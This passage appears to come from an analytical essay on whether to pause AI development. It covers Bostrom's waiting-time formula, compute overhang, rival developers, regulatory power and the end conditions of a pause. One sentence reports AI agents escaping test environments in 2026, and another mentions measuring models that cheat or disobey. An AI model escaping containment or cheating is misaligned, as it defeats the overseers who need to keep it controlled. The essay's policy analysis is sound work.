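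A halt would delay economic gains too. If AI would eventually make the world economy 10% larger, a year's delay would cost about 10% of one year's output, or more than $10 trillion. This loss might hurt people in poor countries most. A halt could also cause a recession, because so much investment depends on the expectation of better models.

### Bostrom's estimate of how long to wait

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting is not safe either. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they would have about 1,400, the average if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

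If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, an immediate launch gives people more years on average as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. That is an argument against a permanent ban. To find the best length for a pause, Bostrom uses the formula

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where t is the wait in years, p is the chance of extinction if developers launch today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch. (If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is about 0.105.) When the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

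Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which is one divided by 40 years. Carlsmith suspects this is too high but has not fully worked out why he and Bostrom differ. The likely reason is that Bostrom spreads people's deaths evenly over time. Most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so well under 2.5% would die in any of the next few years. The table compares some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the waits the same formula gives at the actual death rate.

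| Risk removed each year | Risk at the start | Best wait with Bostrom's 2.5% | Best wait with 0.73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 5% | None | None |
| A tenth | 20% | 8 months | 12 years |
| A tenth | 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| Half | 5% | 7 months | 2 years |
| Half | 20% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Half | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest waits in the last column are overestimates, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. But the difference is still large. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, an immediate launch is better whenever the risk is below about 19% using Bostrom's figure, but only below about 6% using the actual death rate. So even someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably support a halt of several years.

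In both versions, an immediate launch is best if safety work achieves almost nothing, because people would die during the wait without AI becoming much safer. The exception is when the starting risk is very high. The best waiting time is longest when safety progress is slow but still worthwhile.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built an AGI but before they release it widely, because they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. He predicts weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei also thinks a late pause is worth more than an early one. Bostrom's plan assumes that developers can safely keep an AGI in a laboratory while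 they study it. OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments more than once in 2026, and an AGI would presumably be better at escaping.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper. In 2003 he had argued that even very long delays could be right if they made extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs AI risk against other threats to humanity as a whole and still finds that taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational. But selfish people should be willing to accept even more risk, because they will die anyway if they wait too long. This is worrying if a few ageing executives make the decision for everyone.

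In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, though at 58 he might be expected to share that impatience. He fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

### Overhang

If developers stop training while chips and methods keep improving, AI may advance very suddenly when they start again. Belrose calculated in 2023 that if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. After one year it would buy only about 1.3 times as much, so in a short pause most of the gain would come from better methods. If better methods kept making training three to ten times more efficient each year, then after a one-year halt developers could train as if they had four to 13 times as much computing power for the same money.

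A large jump after a halt would probably leave developers roughly where they would have been without one. The danger is that they would skip the models in between. Gradual progress lets people find the faults of each model before the next one appears and gives society time to adapt, and a sudden jump removes both opportunities.

Governments could avoid most of the jump by ending the halt in stages, for example by doubling the permitted size of training runs every few months and testing the results. A halt could also cover chip production and research into better methods, as MIRI proposes, and companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training. Belrose replies that even with a gradual ending, the hardware developers may legally use would improve faster than if there had been no pause, and that politicians would probably handle the ending badly. The second point is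 good, because developers would press for a quick return to full speed.

The argument also assumed that AI would advance gradually if left alone. Belrose expected each increase in computing power to bring smaller gains, and thought nearly all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps. METR's finding makes it less safe to assume gradual progress. If AI is speeding up its own development, continuing could also lead to a sudden jump, and a halt on automated research might make one less likely. Overhang is therefore a serious problem for a pause that ends all at once on a fixed date, but a much smaller one for a halt that governments lift in steps.

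### Less careful developers

Astral Codex Ten's summary of the 2023 debate pointed out that the companies that care most about safety are also the most likely to obey a halt. If their rivals continue, these companies fall behind. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps while still working from home. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries might rent chips abroad. Bostrom adds that if a pause exempts national security, work may move into military programmes that are more secretive and more focused on destructive uses.

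Carlsmith illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. In the example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a less careful rival does, and 10% if neither hurries. If the country stops alone and the rival wins, the risk rises by 10 percentage points, whereas if both stop, it falls by 40. The danger from careless rivals is therefore a strong argument against a long unilateral halt and for an agreed one.

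Bostrom is more favourable to a surgical pause, in which the leading developer stops, because it requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. Its weakness is that it would be short, since the leading developers are only a few months apart.

Carlsmith, who supports restraint, thinks some safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that it might help authoritarian governments. An agreement could in principle keep every country at its current level, but in practice countries that are behind might use the time to catch up. If one of them then gained lasting control over the world, the halt would have prevented one permanent disaster but led to another.

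### Power over the halt

Belrose thinks that even a successful worldwide halt would do more harm than good, because the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Carlsmith does not go that far, but that risk is one of his main worries too.

He is less concerned about regulation within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and its power to ground airliners does not give it a fleet of its own. An AI regulator could work similarly while several companies continued to compete.

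It is hard to find a regulator that two rival countries both trust. To approve a new American model, inspectors might need to see how the company trained it, and American officials would worry that a Chinese inspector would pass on the details. The two countries could share all their methods, but then whichever was ahead would lose its lead. They could put all the permitted work into one joint project, but whoever controlled it might become more powerful than any government. An agreement that only forbids training is therefore in some ways easier to set up than one that also decides when training can safely resume.

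Some power will become concentrated even without a halt. Karpf describes a handful of lightly regulated companies racing for market share and investors' money, and calls this "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A halt might give legislatures time to limit those companies' power. Governments could also divide authority over a halt among several independent bodies, publish their decisions and require regular votes to renew it.

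The power a halt creates depends on how much it has to control. Inspecting a few large data centres is no more intrusive than inspecting nuclear plants. A halt lasting decades would also have to restrict research, and being confident that nobody was doing it in secret would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds "extremely scary". That is a good reason to prefer halts that are shorter or affect only the largest training runs.

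### A pause that never ends

Officials may always find a reason to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Officials will also usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting another decade may suit them personally. After that decade, their successors may feel the same way.

A permanent halt would mean losing whatever superintelligence could safely have provided, including longer lives for people not yet born. Carlsmith agrees that never building it would probably be a serious mistake, but he does not think humanity could keep to that choice, because somebody would eventually get around any halt. Belrose expected enforcement to become harder as training hardware became smaller and cheaper. If they are right, a halt is more likely to collapse too early than to last forever, unless governments impose the kind of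 control over research that Belrose fears.

Legislators could make a halt expire on a set date unless they voted to renew it. This would prevent the halt from continuing by default, but developers would know how long they had to hold out, and the date might arrive before the safety work was finished. The halt could instead end when developers met a condition, but Carlsmith warns against requiring a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus, because other dangers continue in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which requires broad scientific agreement, may therefore set the standard too high. Its signatories could reply that a few dissenting experts would not prevent broad agreement, and that engineers would not open a bridge if half their profession expected it to collapse.

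### Disagreements about facts and about values

Amodei and Lifland both want to make the risk very small, and they disagree mostly about how many years this would take. That is a factual question, as are the chance of a catastrophe, the share of deaths that AI would prevent, and whether governments would end a halt when they should. A halt would itself provide some evidence. Researchers could measure how often a fixed set of models cheats or disobeys, spend six months trying to fix this, and measure again with new tests. If they made hardly any progress, both Amodei's hope for an extra year or two and the case for a short halt would look weaker.

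Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose the risk is 2%, research removes a tenth of it each year, and a safe superintelligence would prevent all deaths. A year's halt would then cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points. That is too little for someone who counts only people now alive, who would need a cut of about 0.73 points, but it might be enough for someone who cares mainly about future generations, who would need only a little more than 0.1. At a risk of 10%, both would accept the halt, so values matter most when the danger is fairly small.

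People also disagree about whose years matter most. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours a shorter wait, as Bostrom points out. Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life and that living much longer adds little would favour a longer wait, because an early disaster would deprive the young of years that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people dislike the illness and loneliness of old age, not the extra years. Whether permanent dictatorship would be almost as bad as extinction is also a question of values.

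Belrose thinks supporters of a moratorium have to prove their case, because governments let most new technologies go ahead. A reader of Belrose's essay on LessWrong replied that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe. Evidence can show whether AI is different, but not how much risk developers should be allowed to impose on people who have not agreed to it. In Bostrom's comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas the executives of a few companies may decide when to launch a superintelligence.
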